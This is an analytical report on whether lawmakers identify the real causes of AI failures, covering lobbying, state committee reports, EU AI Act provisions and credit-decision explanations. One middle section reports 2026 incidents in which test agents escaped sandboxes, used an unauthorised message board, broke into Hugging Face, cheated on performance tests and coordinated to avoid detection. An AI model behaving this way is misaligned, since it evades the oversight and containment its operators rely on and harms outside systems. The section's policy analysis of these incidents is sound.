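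Companies fill much of the gap in legislators' knowledge. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million, although Meta and Google have many interests besides AI. Moran reports that six of the largest technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. In Britain, lgonza and a co-author found that ministers in the technology department met industry representatives about AI 8.7 times as often as they met anyone else between late 2024 and the end of 2025. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 of these meetings, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups combined. The figures don't cover other legislators, but ministers introduce most of the bills that become law in Britain.

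Lobbyists often know the technology well, and some of what they tell legislators is self-interested but true. Jacobson and colleagues describe a 2019 Idaho bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing defendants before trial. The American Bail Coalition, whose members would lose business if courts used such software to release more people, helped draft the bill and complained of trade secrets and "black box technology". A civil liberties lobbyist also told legislators about the state's failed Medicaid formula, which interested some legislators who had opposed the bill. The legislature then unanimously required public access to the documents behind such tools, with no exception for trade secrets.

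The legislators had learned from a real failure, but their remedy suited systems like the Medicaid formula and would do much less for a deep network. The bill had originally required proof that the tools were free of bias, but its sponsor dropped that requirement after opponents objected and legislators questioned whether anyone could do the validation.

A legislator who hears only from lobbyists has no good way to tell which of their claims are true. Hearings and roundtables can bring in other views, but they often cover too many topics to explain any of them. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, an article on the website of Representative Dave Min's office, describes one held in April 2026 for a House subcommittee. Members asked executives and academics about leaks of government data, fake pornography, energy use, military models that might refuse to kill, and whether people were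 "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, did not think so, but he wanted more federal money for safety research because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work".

### Rebuilding the technology office

Congress once had its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. Over 23 years the office produced about 750 reports at the request of committee leaders, and a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators approved the reports. Congress closed the office in 1995 as part of Newt Gingrich's campaign for smaller government. At the time it cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money, which is slightly less than Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on lobbying in 2025.

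The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, took over some of the work. In 2019 it set up a science and technology assessment team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Germany's parliament kept its technology office, which published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT launched. Similar bodies elsewhere belong to a network called EPTA, which has 14 full members and 11 associates.

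The best argument for rebuilding the American office is that it could check what companies tell Congress. In 2023, any competent employee could have told a committee that Andreessen Horowitz was wrong to say that researchers had "resolved" the problem of opacity. That would have required independence and a general knowledge of the field, but no access to a company's systems. The office could not have explained the inner workings of a model that the developer did not understand.

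The office would be worth its cost even if it helped only occasionally. Zach Graves, who wrote a 2018 paper with Kosar on rebuilding it, estimates that an equivalent today would cost nearly $100 million a year. Suppose federal AI rules would prevent $5 billion of harm a year if they addressed the right causes, and none otherwise. The office would pay for itself if it raised the chance of identifying those causes by two percentage points.

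Even that is uncertain. The old office's supporters point to its reports and its low cost, but neither shows that Congress wrote better laws because of it. A new one would struggle to match the salaries of AI companies. Kosar doubts it could attract people at the cutting edge, though he thinks it could hire people who know far more than the average legislator. Graves says it would also have to adapt to a Congress in which committees matter less than they did in the 1990s. Congress already has the power to create such an office and has chosen not to. Kosar notes that voters tend to think Congress has too many staff, which gives politicians little reason to argue for more.

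### An experiment that could settle it

None of this research shows whether legislators who understand the causes of AI failures write better laws, but an experiment could. Researchers would explain to one randomly chosen group of legislators past failures whose causes specialists agree on, such as Idaho's discarded records or the X-ray model that relied on chest drains. A second group would get an equally vivid briefing that AI is dangerous, without an explanation of causes, and a third would get no briefing.

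Some weeks later, the researchers would describe a new failure to all three groups, along with two bills, only one of which addressed its cause. The results might look like this:

| Briefing | Support for the bill that addresses the cause | Support for the other bill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| AI is dangerous | 70% | 70% |
| Why systems failed | 70% | 40% |

These figures are invented, but they show why the researchers would need to offer two bills. A campaign that counted only supporters of the first bill would conclude that both briefings had worked equally well. Support for the second bill shows that one briefing made legislators keener on regulation in general, while the other helped them choose between the bills. The researchers could then ask independent specialists to judge which causes various real bills addressed, and follow how the same legislators voted on them.

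Recruiting enough legislators would be difficult. Researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 60%, and Jacobson and colleagues got only 129 responses nationwide. Zelizer's method would help. About 75 legislators and 16 bills give some 1,200 combinations of a legislator and a bill, about 300 of which include a briefing, and researchers can compare how the same legislator treats different bills. The comparison would be less reliable if legislators talked to one another, because some of those without a briefing would learn from those who had one.

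The experiment could also support the view that legislators do not need to understand why AI systems fail. If the explanations improved their knowledge but not their choice of bill, the money for educating them might do more good at the agencies that write the detailed rules.

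## Whether laws address the causes that incidents reveal

Surveys provide little evidence about whether legislators understand AI failures, but legislators write committee reports, bills, and letters to companies after accidents. If they usually misdiagnose failures, the causes given in these documents should differ from those investigators find.

### What state committees worried about

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares reports by American state committees on AI with the research literature. At the time, 31 states had set up such committees, and 18 of them had published reports. The reports run from 5 to 100 pages, and almost all date from 2023 to 2025.

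The researchers used a catalogue called the AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 700 risks from 65 documents into 24 categories. They marked every explicit warning in the state reports and assigned it to one or more categories. A remark that privacy is important did not count, but a warning that personal data might leak did. They then worked out what share of the state reports, and what share of the catalogue's documents, mentioned each kind of risk. These are some of the results:

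| Risk | State reports | Research documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 61% | 63% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 50% | 17% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 50% | 33% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 27% | 32% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 22% | 56% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

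None of the 18 committees warned that an AI system might pursue goals that conflict with people's, though nearly half of the research documents mention this risk. Chance is very unlikely to explain the omission. If each committee had had a 48% chance of mentioning the risk, the probability of all 18 leaving it out would be about 1 in 130,000. Most of the committees wrote before AI agents were in wide use, and many were mainly concerned with what their own state agencies should buy. But the research documents are no newer than March 2025, so timing may not fully explain the difference.

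The figure for capability and robustness matters more for everyday products. Only four of the 18 committees warned that a system might lack the necessary ability or fail under new conditions, which supports Raji and colleagues' complaint that policymakers assume AI works. However, Migineishvili and colleagues classify the difference between the committees and the catalogue as weak. They also acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because the catalogue draws on documents written to classify risks, while the committees had other jobs, such as promoting economic growth.

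A committee could mention all 24 categories of risk and be wrong about the cause of every one, because a harm such as discrimination has many possible causes. The committees' explanations and remedies are better evidence of what they understood. They often blamed unequal performance on biased training data, and many argued that transparency would help to reduce bias. They favoured public education about AI, risk assessments and human oversight, but they often listed remedies separately from risks, so a reader cannot tell which cause each remedy is meant to remove. One committee simply recommended that the state "enact legal protections against misuse of AI". The reports therefore show more clearly that the committees were vague than that they were wrong.

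### What investigators found

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, spent 20 months investigating the 2018 Arizona crash involving an Uber test car. It found that the immediate cause was the human supervisor's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little to keep supervisors alert, Arizona for weak oversight of testing, and the victim for crossing outside a crosswalk.

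Some of the technical faults were in the design around the car's perception system. Each time the system changed its classification of the woman, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would move into the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from crossings, and had added a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid false alarms. An inspector could have learned all this from the engineers without understanding the perception model's weights.

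The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies testing self-driving cars to submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary, and that NHTSA evaluate them. It also recommended that Arizona require a plan for dealing with inattentive supervisors before allowing tests. These proposals fit the causes well, but the prosecution addressed only the supervisor's inattention. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the supervisor pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

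In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay childcare benefits. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021. From 2013, the authority had used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones. The Dutch data protection regulator found in 2020 that the model scored applications partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch national, and called this discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no explanation of the scores.

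A parliamentary committee found another cause in the benefits law and the way officials and judges applied it. A parent who could not account for a small part of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit. For example, someone who had received €12,000 and lacked receipts for €300 might have to repay all €12,000. The committee criticised parliament along with ministers, officials and judges. No rule about AI would have changed how parents were treated once they were flagged, even if it had made the model perfectly unbiased.

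The third failure involved a tool that Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the tool on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The tool missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was correct. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

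There is no agreed explanation for the failure of Epic's sepsis model. In *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, Santoro (2026) blames the hospital's records, because staff had entered test results and vital signs late or in places the model could not read. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, criticised Epic for basing the training target on billing codes. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which is of little use to a doctor who has not noticed it yet. The model was a fairly simple regression, so opacity did not cause the failure, but Epic's secrecy made it harder for hospitals to judge the tool. In 2024 the US health department required developers of certified record software to tell hospitals how they built and tested such models, but in late 2025 it proposed dropping the requirement.

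The 2026 break-ins happened while companies were testing the hacking ability of AI agents. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* sets out OpenAI's published timeline. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission, but did not understand the implications. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing in July, and the agents quickly re-established the message board. Between 10 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

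Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own models between July and September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It also faults the models for pursuing their tasks recklessly and discounting evidence that the systems around them were real. Fixing the misconfiguration would have prevented these break-ins, but it would not have made the models less reckless.

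Several recent laws and bills apply when a company releases a model, which would have been too late for these tests. The main agent in the OpenAI incident ran on a research model that the company used only internally. California's new law on independent verification covers frontier models released on the market, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Senator Richard Blumenthal is promoting the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act as a response to the Hugging Face breach. A press release on Capitol Releases describes a programme that would require developers to submit information to the Department of Energy before deploying an advanced system. That requirement would have helped only if internal use counted as deployment.

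Another California law, SB 53, does cover internal use. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use themselves. But it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a company could follow its published plan fully and still allow a break-in that causes less harm than that.

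OpenAI has asked Congress to require written notice when a model circumvents security controls. If that duty had applied in late May, the government might have had about six weeks' warning of the attack. But OpenAI's staff did not grasp the importance of what they saw, so the duty would need to cover any unauthorised connection, whether or not they thought it mattered. Representative Ted Lieu wants federal law to require a "kill switch". OpenAI could already have stopped its own tests in May, but its staff did not realise they needed to, and a switch would not have alerted them.

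| Failure | Causes | Provision aimed at a cause | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car | Inattentive supervisor, poor risk assessment, no plan for pedestrians away from crossings | Compulsory safety assessments, as the NTSB recommended | Dangers that neither the company nor its regulator thinks of |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Nationality as an indicator of risk, and full repayment for small errors | Data protection law | The repayment rule |
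| Epic sepsis model | Disputed: poor records or the wrong training target | US rule on telling hospitals how a model was built and tested | Hospitals that do not act on the information |
| OpenAI tests | Weak isolation, a missed warning, and agents that evaded controls | Compulsory notice when a model circumvents security controls | Warnings that staff do not recognise |
| Anthropic tests | Accidental internet connection and reckless models | SB 53's duty to manage risks from internal use | Break-ins too small to count as catastrophic |

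Every row contains a provision that addresses at least part of the cause, which counts against the claim that lawmakers always misdiagnose AI failures. But officials and companies proposed several of these provisions after an investigation had found what went wrong. Data protection law and SB 53 already applied when the failures occurred, and neither prevented them. Five well-known cases also cannot show how often laws fail to address the causes of AI failures. Santoro complains that hardly anyone compares the number of AI harms with the number of occasions when they could have happened. Failures that nobody investigated may also have had quite different causes.

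### What senators asked OpenAI

In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions about the Hugging Face breach and the company's response, as Axios first reported (*Scoop*, 2026). He also demanded internal communications, detailed technical information and the reasoning behind leaders' decisions (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

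Hawley mainly blamed OpenAI's management. He called it "reckless" that the company had not acted more drastically once its researchers knew about the agents' behaviour. That charge fits OpenAI's own timeline, in which testing resumed weeks after a clear warning. He also accused the company of redacting important details from its report, cited Anthropic researchers who put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years above 10%, and asked who would be liable "when AI goes rogue". Press accounts of the letter do not mention how OpenAI trained the agents, though its demand for technical information is broad enough to include that.

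At about the same time, Senator Blumenthal sent OpenAI a letter with seven questions (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He asked for a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment and every website they had used to coordinate. He asked how OpenAI had missed nearly 20,000 of their posts on public websites, when it had learned of them, and whether it had restricted what outside investigators could see. He also asked about the role of the company's safety committee. The remaining two questions were about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just released and described as "less monitorable". Blumenthal asked how OpenAI had assessed the effect of certain design changes on oversight, and why it had released the model anyway.

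All of these questions are about noticing, controlling or disclosing what agents do. The letter describes agents that looked for ways to cheat on performance tests and coordinated to avoid detection, but none of its questions is about what in their training produced this behaviour. An obvious question would have been whether OpenAI had rewarded agents for high scores regardless of how they got them, since reward hacking often starts that way.

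Members of the House focused on similar causes. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez request briefing from OpenAI following serious AI security incident* says members of both parties asked how the models had bypassed safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner. In a letter, Representative Casar's office blamed "improper sandboxing" (failure to properly isolate software under test) "and flawed cybersecurity practices".

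These questions are sensible because poor isolation and missed warnings were real causes, and a congressional investigator can check who authorised a test and when. But the models' tendency to compromise other systems could also cause trouble outside a test, and OpenAI may not know which part of the training produced it. OpenAI found that the safeguards in its products made its models more than a hundred times less likely to do this. Suppose an agent without safeguards tries it in one task out of 100. A hundredfold reduction leaves one in 10,000, so if customers set a million tasks a day, there would still be 100 attempts daily, and a law on isolating test machines would not prevent them.

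Senator Chris Van Hollen called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). That access could help to find the deeper causes, and legislators would no longer depend entirely on the company for a diagnosis.

### Bad data as the cause

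Article 10 of the EU's AI Act reflects the explanation that many state committees favoured. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those used to assess borrowers, job applicants or benefit claims. Their makers must train and test them on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Makers must also look for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and consider where and how customers will use the system.

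These data requirements would catch many failures. Idaho's officials would have struggled to show that their data was complete, because they had discarded two-thirds of the records. A company selling software that reads medical scans across Europe would have to check whether images from one hospital were representative of those from others. The Dutch tax authority would have had to examine its model for bias, and might have questioned the use of nationality years earlier.

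However, good data cannot correct a bad training goal. The racing boat that circled in the lagoon was trained on accurate scores. Better training data also would not have made Uber's supervisor watch the road.

Santoro points out that "data" also has two meanings, the collection a system learns from and the information it receives in use. In February 2026 an American missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed 165 people. A preliminary military investigation attributed the strike to outdated targeting data that listed the school as a military facility. A person using the same database would have made the same mistake, and so would a system trained on perfect data. The AI Act does not cover military systems, but similar errors occur in hospitals and banks. Article 10 of the Act covers training and testing data, and a separate article makes the organisation using a high-risk system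 responsible for the relevance of the inputs it controls.

Santoro warns that policymakers who treat every failure as a data problem will spend too little on testing the systems themselves, while those who always blame the system will resist technology that only needed better data. The AI Act partly guards against the first mistake because its requirements for high-risk systems go beyond data to include risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A high-risk system with excellent data can therefore still break the law.

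### Computing power as the cause

Other provisions are based on the assumption that models trained with more computation are more capable, and that more capable models are more dangerous. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same number Sanders chose for his pause. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

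A threshold is practical because a company can estimate the figure before it trains the model, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. It also puts the heaviest duties on the few firms that can pay for such training, including the kind of company whose agents broke into other systems in 2026.

But it excludes systems like the Epic model by an enormous margin. Epic developed that model from about 405,000 patient encounters. If the formula had 100 inputs and training took 1,000 passes through the data, with four operations per input each time, the total would be

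405,000 × 100 × 4 × 1,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹¹

The European threshold is about 60 trillion times higher than this, yet hundreds of hospitals used the model. The Dutch model was also a specialised scoring tool, not a general-purpose one.

Thresholds also become outdated as training methods improve. Suppose developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach a given level of ability. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ next year and about 3 × 10²⁴ the year after, which is below the European threshold, but it would be just as dangerous. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but only after someone recognises the danger.

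Training computation explains only part of why a system fails, even when the model is very large. The amount is the same whether a company runs one copy or a thousand that can message each other, and whether the copies run on isolated machines or have passwords to other systems. In the 2026 tests, the agents' connections to the outside world mattered as much as their ability.

A legislator could fairly answer that a threshold only decides who has to comply, and that the duties attached to it are what prevent failures. The AI Act combines its threshold with a list of high-risk uses, including deciding on public benefits, so a small model can still face strict rules. A law that relied on a threshold alone, as Sanders's pause does, would not have affected any of the three older failures.

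### Rules against the harm itself

Some of these gaps would matter less if legislators prohibited harms regardless of their cause, as the hypothetical liability bill did for break-ins. But in the Dutch case, the law already forbade what the tax authority was doing, and the regulator still didn't publish its finding until 2020, about seven years after the model came into use. Parents could see that the authority was demanding money, but not that a model had scored them or that nationality was a factor. Hugging Face, by contrast, noticed the attack on its own systems. According to a letter from Representative Casar's office, the company announced the incident on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security staff noticed anything unusual. A rule against harm can work quickly when the victim can recognise the harm. When only the operator's records would reveal it, legislators also have to require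 someone to check those records, which means deciding what to look for.

Legislators can also reply that it is unreasonable to expect them to get the causes right when experts disagree, as they do about the sepsis model. If Santoro is correct, hospitals should improve their record-keeping. If Singh is correct, Epic should have trained the model on a better target. Epic argued that hospitals needed to adjust the alert settings to their own patients. A law that required only one of these remedies would probably do little good if a different explanation were correct.

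A legislature could instead require every hospital to run such a model silently for a few months, compare its alerts with what happened to the patients, and use it only if it caught enough cases. Whichever explanation was correct, the Michigan hospital would have found that the model missed two patients in three and known not to rely on it, though repairing the model would still have required finding out why it failed.

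## Whether a duty to explain can be written so that it means something

A refused borrower wants to know why the bank turned her down. Running a model silently for a few months, as a hospital might, shows how often it is wrong but doesn't explain a particular decision. American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s, and European law gives similar rights to people who face automated decisions. But when the system is opaque, the lender may not know the reasons either, and the software that supplies them leaves the lender a good deal of choice about which ones to give.

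### What the law requires

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it. It was less clear what information would have met this requirement. Vienna's administrative court thought she should get at least the data about her and the mathematical formula behind the score, according to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law.

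The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on the case in February 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, a detailed description of every step is not enough either. The court suggested that a company might instead tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

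Under the ruling, neither printing a formula nobody can read nor refusing on grounds of secrecy counts as compliance. But the ruling rests on the assumption that someone can give a short and true account of the procedure, and there may not be one for a deep network.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also gives people significantly affected by certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The GDPR right covers automated decisions. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score counts as one only if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 86 covers any decision taken "on the basis of" a system's output, so a bank could not avoid it by having a loan officer sign the refusal.

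It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, until December 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the postponement covers three sections of the Act's third chapter, and the rest of the Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it appears to be in force. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender might argue that Article 86 doesn't apply to any system until those rules take effect.

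American law is older and more detailed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must state its specific reasons. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered and include every principal one, but the lender need not say how each factor affected the result. Official guidance adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. Typical reasons are "length of employment" and "limited credit experience".

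Congress wanted the notices to help people correct mistakes and improve their credit, and to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions. Some analysts quoted by O'Shaughnessy think the notices rarely help consumers. An officer at one lender defended them on the grounds that they make developers ask, before choosing a variable, "are you comfortable telling the world that this is what you're relying on?" If that is right, the duty can improve a model even if no applicant reads the notice.

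In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces Regulation B, told lenders that they must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons accurately. It warned in a footnote that explanations based on an approximate copy of a model might not be accurate enough. The bureau withdrew the document, officially *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, in May 2025. The withdrawal did not repeal the duty in Regulation B, but it removed the agency's clearest warning about post-hoc explanations, which are the usual way to get reasons out of an opaque model.

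### How a lender finds its reasons

Suppose the bank's model predicts each applicant's chance of default from two inputs, A (existing debt) and B (time in the current job). It puts one applicant's chance at 0.90, and the bank refuses her. To find the main reason, the bank can use Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the gains from a joint effort among those who contributed. A popular program called SHAP applies this method to models.

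The bank chooses a reference group, such as all its recent applicants. The model's average score for the group is 0.30. The software then puts the applicant's debt into everyone's file, leaves their job histories alone and runs the model again, and the average rises to 0.50. If it instead puts in her job history and leaves their debts alone, the average is 0.40. If it puts in both, every file matches hers and the score is 0.90.

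Adding her debt therefore raises the score by 0.20 if the software adds it first, and by 0.50 if it adds her job history first. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

A (debt) = ½ × (0.50 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.35

B (job) = ½ × (0.40 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.25

The two values add up to 0.60, the gap between her score and the group's average. Her notice would give debt as the main reason.

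The bank might instead compare her with people who applied for loans to pay off other debts. Many of them owe about as much as she does, so putting her debt into their files changes little:

| Whose data the model uses | All applicants | Applicants with other debts to pay off |
|---|---|---|
| The group's debt and job history | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Her debt, the group's job history | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| The group's debt, her job history | 0.40 | 0.80 |
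| Her debt and job history | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Shapley value of her debt** | **0.35** | **0.05** |
| **Shapley value of her job history** | **0.25** | **0.25** |

Her notice would now say that she had not been in her job long enough. The model, her application and the refusal have not changed, and the bank has made no arithmetic mistake. But she would now wait, whereas before she would probably have tried to pay off her debt.

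Both reasons are true. The first calculation explains why she scored worse than applicants in general, and the second why she scored worse than people already in debt. The method also relies on a convention for dividing combined effects. In the first group, her debt alone adds 0.20 and her job history alone adds 0.10, and the remaining 0.30 appears only when the two occur together. Shapley values split that 0.30 equally between them. The equal split is fair in a mathematical sense, but nothing inside the model makes it the correct one.

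Regulation B leaves the choice to the lender. One method in its official commentary compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, which would point to debt here, but the commentary says various methods are acceptable.

### Explanations between adversaries

Discretion does little harm when the giver and the recipient of an explanation want the same thing. A company that sells software for detecting skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to understand its mistakes. But a bank that has refused a loan would prefer an explanation the applicant cannot use in court. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that most legal duties to explain arise where the two sides' interests conflict, while much of the research on explanation methods assumes that they align.

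Bordt and colleagues tested how much freedom a firm has to choose the explanation it gives, and found that switching methods can be enough to change it. When they applied four methods to one prediction by one model, SHAP gave great weight to the first input on the list, while another method gave most weight to the ninth. Some methods produce counterfactuals, which are statements such as "you would have received the loan if your income had been €10,000 higher", and the CJEU has suggested a similar kind of explanation. On a standard set of German credit records, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant, so a bank could choose the one that suited it.

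A firm can also change the explanation by changing the model. Two quite different models agreed on 94% of their predictions for a set of diabetes records, but SHAP could produce different explanations even when they agreed about a patient. The most worrying result comes from breast cancer data, on which Bordt and colleagues trained one model properly, to 96% accuracy, and another of the same type with randomly shuffled diagnoses, so that it could learn nothing useful. The explanations for the two were hard to tell apart. A regulator who saw only explanations might therefore not notice that a model was worthless.

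Even with full access, a regulator could not determine which reason was the right one, because for a complicated model no unique reason exists. An inspector with the source code could confirm that the bank had run SHAP properly, but could not show that it had chosen the wrong reference group. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, for example by comparing how often it refuses creditworthy men and women. If the law insists on real explanations, they think only simple models that people can read, as Rudin recommends, can satisfy it.

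Their experiments used small public datasets and show what a bank could do, but not whether any bank does it. The advice to ignore explanations also suits an examiner better than an applicant. An applicant cannot query the model a thousand times, and she may only want to know whether the bank has confused her with someone else of the same name. For that she needs a list of the data it used about her, which she can check against her own records. The first part of the CJEU's test, which data the company used, is therefore much easier to enforce than the second, how it used them. In the Netherlands, parents given such a list would have learned years earlier that the tax authority was considering their nationality.

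A regulator could also reduce the lender's discretion by prescribing the method. If every bank had to compare applicants with everyone who had applied to it in the past year, our bank could not switch to the second group when debt was an awkward reason to give. The choice of group would still be somewhat arbitrary, but the regulator would make it, and an inspector could repeat the calculation.

In *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring*, Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026) propose that governments accredit independent firms to explain lenders' models. The firms would examine the models in secure facilities and write two standard reports. The consumer's report would give the main factors in the decision, some realistic changes that might alter the result, and a warning that the explanation is approximate. The supervisor's report would describe the whole model, including how stable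 its explanations are and how it treats different groups. One legal obstacle is that a reference group consists of real people's data, which the bank collected for other purposes. Bauer and colleagues want regulators to clarify when a lender may use that data to explain decisions.

Lenders would presumably pay these firms, so the firms would face the same temptation to be lenient as Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. Bauer and colleagues would forbid a firm to certify models it had helped design and scrutinise any firm that depended on a few large clients. They do not rely on reputation to keep the firms honest, because outsiders cannot easily judge the quality of an explanation.

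### Seven drafts in ten weeks

Prescribing the method makes explanations comparable but does not make them comprehensible. For *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues (2024) spent ten weeks testing whether anyone could write a clear, practical and enforceable rule on explanation. Two undergraduates did most of the work. A sociology student drafted the rules, and a computer science student had to comply with them. Each had a doctoral student and a professor as advisers.

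After a week of reading, they worked in seven weekly rounds. In each, the sociology student wrote a rule, and the computer science student produced explanations and evidence of compliance for models that predicted sepsis, heart disease or loan defaults, or looked for cancer in ultrasound images. Often she tried to satisfy the rule's wording with a deliberately bad model or explanation. The whole team then discussed what had gone wrong, and the sociology student started again.

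The first drafts were mostly about data and fairness. One required developers to list every protected characteristic, such as race or age, that a medical system used. Half of the second week's draft was about disclosing data. The student had started from his knowledge of health policy and from what journalists and social scientists were writing about AI, which mostly concerned bias, accuracy and where data came from. The engineers had no reason to object, because they could reuse existing standard formats for documenting data. Nobody had a comparable format for telling a patient why a model had produced a particular result. American state committees, which often blamed biased data for unequal results, may have focused on data for similar reasons.

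In one attempt at cheating, the computer science student trained a sepsis model on unbalanced data to bias its predictions. She explained that the model gave great weight to age in patients over 50 and treated it as unimportant in younger ones. The policy side could tell that something was wrong, and its questions exposed the bias. Throughout the project, the team recognised bad explanations before it could agree on what a good one was. It became suspicious of any that were evasive, rambling, oddly short or full of charts. This is encouraging for regulators, but the team knew that cheating was part of the exercise. An official with 5,000 ordinary notices to read would be less alert, and would find nothing suspicious in the bank's two notices about debt and job history.

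An early draft required developers to indicate the "confidence" of each output, and the next required them to disclose and justify their method of "confidence scoring". The engineers did not know whether this meant the probability the model attached to its prediction, the model's general accuracy or a score from the explanation software. They added that some models' probabilities are not reliable. The student then tried referring to "industry best practices", but the industry had not agreed on any, and he eventually dropped the subject. A word that seems obvious to a legislator can have several technical meanings, and a developer can comply with whichever is easiest.

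Everyone understood the length limits, but they failed too. The student worried that companies would bury people in text, so he first asked for something "concise, precise, and non-technical" and then set a maximum of three lines of 12-point type. The engineers could not fit enough into three lines, and the limit ruled out pictures. When he removed it, the explanations became longer and easier to understand. A length limit is easy to enforce, but it doesn't measure whether people can understand the explanation.

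Some disagreements came from assumptions that neither side had written down. An early explanation for the heart disease model named age and sex as the key factors. The policy side preferred a later one that also showed cholesterol, because patients can do something about it. The engineers wrote their loan explanations for regulators and loan officers until the policy side asked what the refused customer would be told. A rule that only requires developers to "explain the decision" lets them choose who the explanation is for and what purpose it serves.

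In the sixth week an adviser suggested asking how a developer would prevent users from misunderstanding the output. The team realised that all its evidence so far, such as accuracy figures and SHAP charts, showed only what the developer had supplied. Requiring a certain reading level would not establish whether users understood it either, since a reader can follow every sentence and still draw the wrong conclusion. Only a study in which real users read the explanation and answered questions about it could establish that.

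The draft from the seventh week was much better than the first. Its stated purpose was to respect the dignity of users and of the people a decision affects. It required a guide in plain language, with examples of a good use and a dangerous one. It also required that people affected be told that a system was involved, who had used it, what it had recommended, which important personal data it had used and how to report a mistake. But it did not require developers to show that the explanations worked, although the team had decided a week earlier that such evidence was valuable.

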